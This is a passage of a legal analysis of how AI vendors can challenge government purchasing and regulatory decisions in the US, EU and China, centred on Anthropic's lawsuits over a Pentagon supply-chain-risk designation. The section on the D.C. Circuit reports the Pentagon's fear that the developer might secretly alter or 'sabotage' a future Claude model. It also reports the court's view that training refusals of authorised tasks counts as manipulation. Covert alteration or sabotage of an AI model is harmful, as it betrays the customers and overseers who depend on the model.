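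The agency could also have terminated the contract for convenience from the start, or let it lapse. Courts rarely interfere with either choice unless the vendor proves bad faith. Contract law therefore protects a vendor's reputation and right to payment for past work better than its future business.

### Vague criteria, outside speech and retaliation

Three Supreme Court cases show what the Constitution might add.

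In 1990 Congress told the National Endowment for the Arts to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs when it awarded grants. Four performance artists and an artists' association objected that the criteria were vague and discriminated by viewpoint. The Supreme Court upheld the criteria by 8 votes to 1 in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that such words could be too vague for a criminal law, but she thought imprecision mattered less when the government acts as a patron.

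An agency accused of applying a vague neutrality clause would rely on *Finley*, arguing that the government has at least as much reason to be selective when it buys a product as when it funds art. The vendor could reply that the arts endowment only had to *consider* decency, while the Energy Department can end a contract over bias. O'Connor also warned that the case would be different if officials used subjective criteria to penalise disfavoured views. The vendor would therefore do better to contest a particular decision than the word "nonpartisan". Its best evidence might be that the agency had excused an equally strong conservative slant in a rival's model.

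*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) concerned groups that received federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad. Congress required them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The US Supreme Court struck down that requirement 6–2 because the condition controlled what the groups said outside the programme as well as how they spent the money.

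This case would help a vendor if an agency accepted the government version of its chatbot but punished the vendor because the public version seemed partisan. Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) made a related argument against conditions that reach outside a contract, in a brief supporting Anthropic. The agency could reply that both versions use the same model, so the public chatbot's answers are evidence about the one it bought. It could also reply that the vendor can still sell a separate public version with any slant it likes. This second reply is strong if the agency tests only its own copy. The vendor might find two versions too expensive, but a court could well regard the expense as an ordinary cost of government business.

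Keen Umbehr collected rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners, who then ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court decided by 7 votes to 2 that the First Amendment protects existing contractors from retaliation for speech. Judges use a test from *Pickering*, an earlier case about a schoolteacher, to weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a customer. The government can also win by proving that it would have ended the contract even without the speech.

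If a vendor's chief executive criticised the president and an agency called the vendor's chatbot partisan a week later, the timing would support a claim of retaliation. But the agency could cite a poor result on a bias test, and a hostile official would probably find one among the many available. The vendor's case would be weaker if it had kept quiet and only the chatbot's answers had caused offence. A court would then have to decide whether those answers were the company's speech or just the product the agency was paying for.

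No known lawsuit has challenged Executive Order 14319 itself. A vendor would normally need a concrete injury to sue, such as a lost contract, and no agency has publicly ended a contract over the Unbiased AI Principles. Lawfare's view that the order is probably constitutional therefore remains untested.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest real test of the government's power as a customer, although it arose over limits on use rather than neutrality. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under policies that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but in autumn 2025 it demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

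On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke a law that could force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Formal supply-chain risk designations under two laws followed.

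Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review one of the designations. The company said the government was punishing it for speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) questioned that claim, and the two courts later disagreed about it.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that Hegseth and Trump had tied the punishment to the company's rhetoric and ideology. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo that officials finished after the public announcements. Its author emailed Anthropic on 4 March, a day after the designation, to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin didn't think someone who feared sabotage would write that.

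The Pentagon argued that it had lost trust in Anthropic and feared the company might secretly alter a future version of Claude. Lin held that the *Pickering* test didn't apply because barring private companies from dealing with Anthropic went far beyond ending a contract. She also held that the government would have lost under the test anyway, and found that officials had denied the company notice and a chance to respond. But under her ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another vendor, and agencies can still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic.

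The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation, although it expected Anthropic to suffer "some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial control over military AI purchases during an armed conflict.

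On 25 September the same court upheld the designation, two to one. The law it applied covers the risk that any person may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product, while the law in the California case refers to an adversary. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk.

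The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it agreed that Anthropic's speech was protected but found "no causal connection" between that speech and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. The majority excused the lack of advance notice because war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

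On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably take the case, given its record of reversing rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the California injunction still blocks the wider ban.

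The case supports the critics' claim that the government can use its role as a customer to put pressure on a vendor's other business. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the sanctions, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. But it kept criticising the government and selling to the public, and it won its first injunction in 17 days. A small vendor might not have been able to afford two lawsuits or survived long enough to benefit from them.

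The case is much weaker evidence about neutrality. Trump used the word "woke", but the Pentagon wanted Claude to accept more military uses, and the designation didn't depend on a bias test or the Unbiased AI Principles. Judge Lin expressly declined to decide Anthropic's claims of viewpoint discrimination. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning might still affect refusals, because if training a model to decline authorised tasks can make its developer a supply-chain risk, vendors have a reason to remove refusals from models they sell to the military, including refusals unrelated to politics.

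### The right to be heard in Europe

The AI Act gives providers several chances to object before going to court. A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, even if the model is above the computing threshold. Before ordering a change, the European Commission must normally state its grounds and give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though it can act first in an emergency. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response.

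Suppose the Commission tells a provider to stop its model from writing "radicalising" arguments about immigration. The provider could argue that weaker models pose the same risk, which would put the risk outside the Act's definition. It could then appeal to proportionality, which requires a measure to serve a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary and impose no excessive burden. Limiting bulk use, for example, would be less restrictive than banning the arguments for everyone.

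The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information. Any limit on this freedom must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. The Commission would probably answer that mass manipulation threatens other people's rights, and that judges should allow the Commission some discretion in complex technical assessments.

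EU judges sometimes accept severe limits on speech, so invoking freedom of expression won't automatically defeat a content restriction. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, EU governments banned the broadcaster RT from European airwaves and websites. RT France sued, and the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, applied the Charter and upheld the ban. A state broadcaster that supports a war is very different from a chatbot answering private questions, so the ruling is a poor guide to how courts would treat ordinary political answers.

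A provider has two months to ask the General Court to annul a decision, and it can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can also change a fine, and may raise it. The decision normally stays in force during the case. The provider can ask for a suspension, but it has to show a plausible case and serious, irreparable harm, and ordinary financial losses rarely qualify. Even then, the court may refuse if the public interest outweighs that harm. In 2023 the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish an archive of advertisements. The Court of Justice reversed this six months later because it gave more weight to the EU's interest in enforcing the law than to Amazon's probable losses.

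No court is known to have reviewed the Commission's reading of "systemic risk". Providers can challenge only acts with binding legal effects, and the private compliance dialogues that the Commission prefers may produce no such acts. A company that changes its model after such a dialogue has nothing to appeal, much like a Chinese provider that follows a regulator's advice.

### Delay, cost and interim harm

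| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a ruling | Normally 60 days for reconsideration and six months for a trial court | 17 days to Anthropic's first injunction and 200 to its defeat in the D.C. Circuit; contract appeals can take over a year | About 26 months for the retailer Zalando's challenge under the Digital Services Act |
| Harm while waiting | The order applies unless officials or a court suspend it | The vendor usually loses the work unless a court issues an injunction | The decision applies unless a court suspends it, but a company can usually cover a fine with a bank guarantee |
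| What the winner gets | Annulment or a new decision | Payment for past work in a contract case; an injunction in a constitutional one | Annulment or a smaller fine |

Chinese procedures are the fastest on paper, but no AI provider is known to have tested them. Court fees are a poor guide to the expense and risk of suing in China, the EU and the United States. The fee for an administrative lawsuit in China is only 50 yuan, but suing may damage relations with a regulator whose approval the provider needs. The EU courts charge nothing for an ordinary case, although the loser normally pays the other side's legal costs. In the United States, a company worth no more than $7 million with no more than 500 employees can sometimes recover its lawyers' fees from the government, but larger vendors generally pay their own.

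Developers also replace their models every few months, so a provider that wins after six months in China or 26 months in Luxembourg may obtain permission for a chatbot that nobody uses any more. A European or American judgment would still help clarify the broad terms for every other developer. But the company that sues pays the legal costs while its competitors share the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for another to sue.
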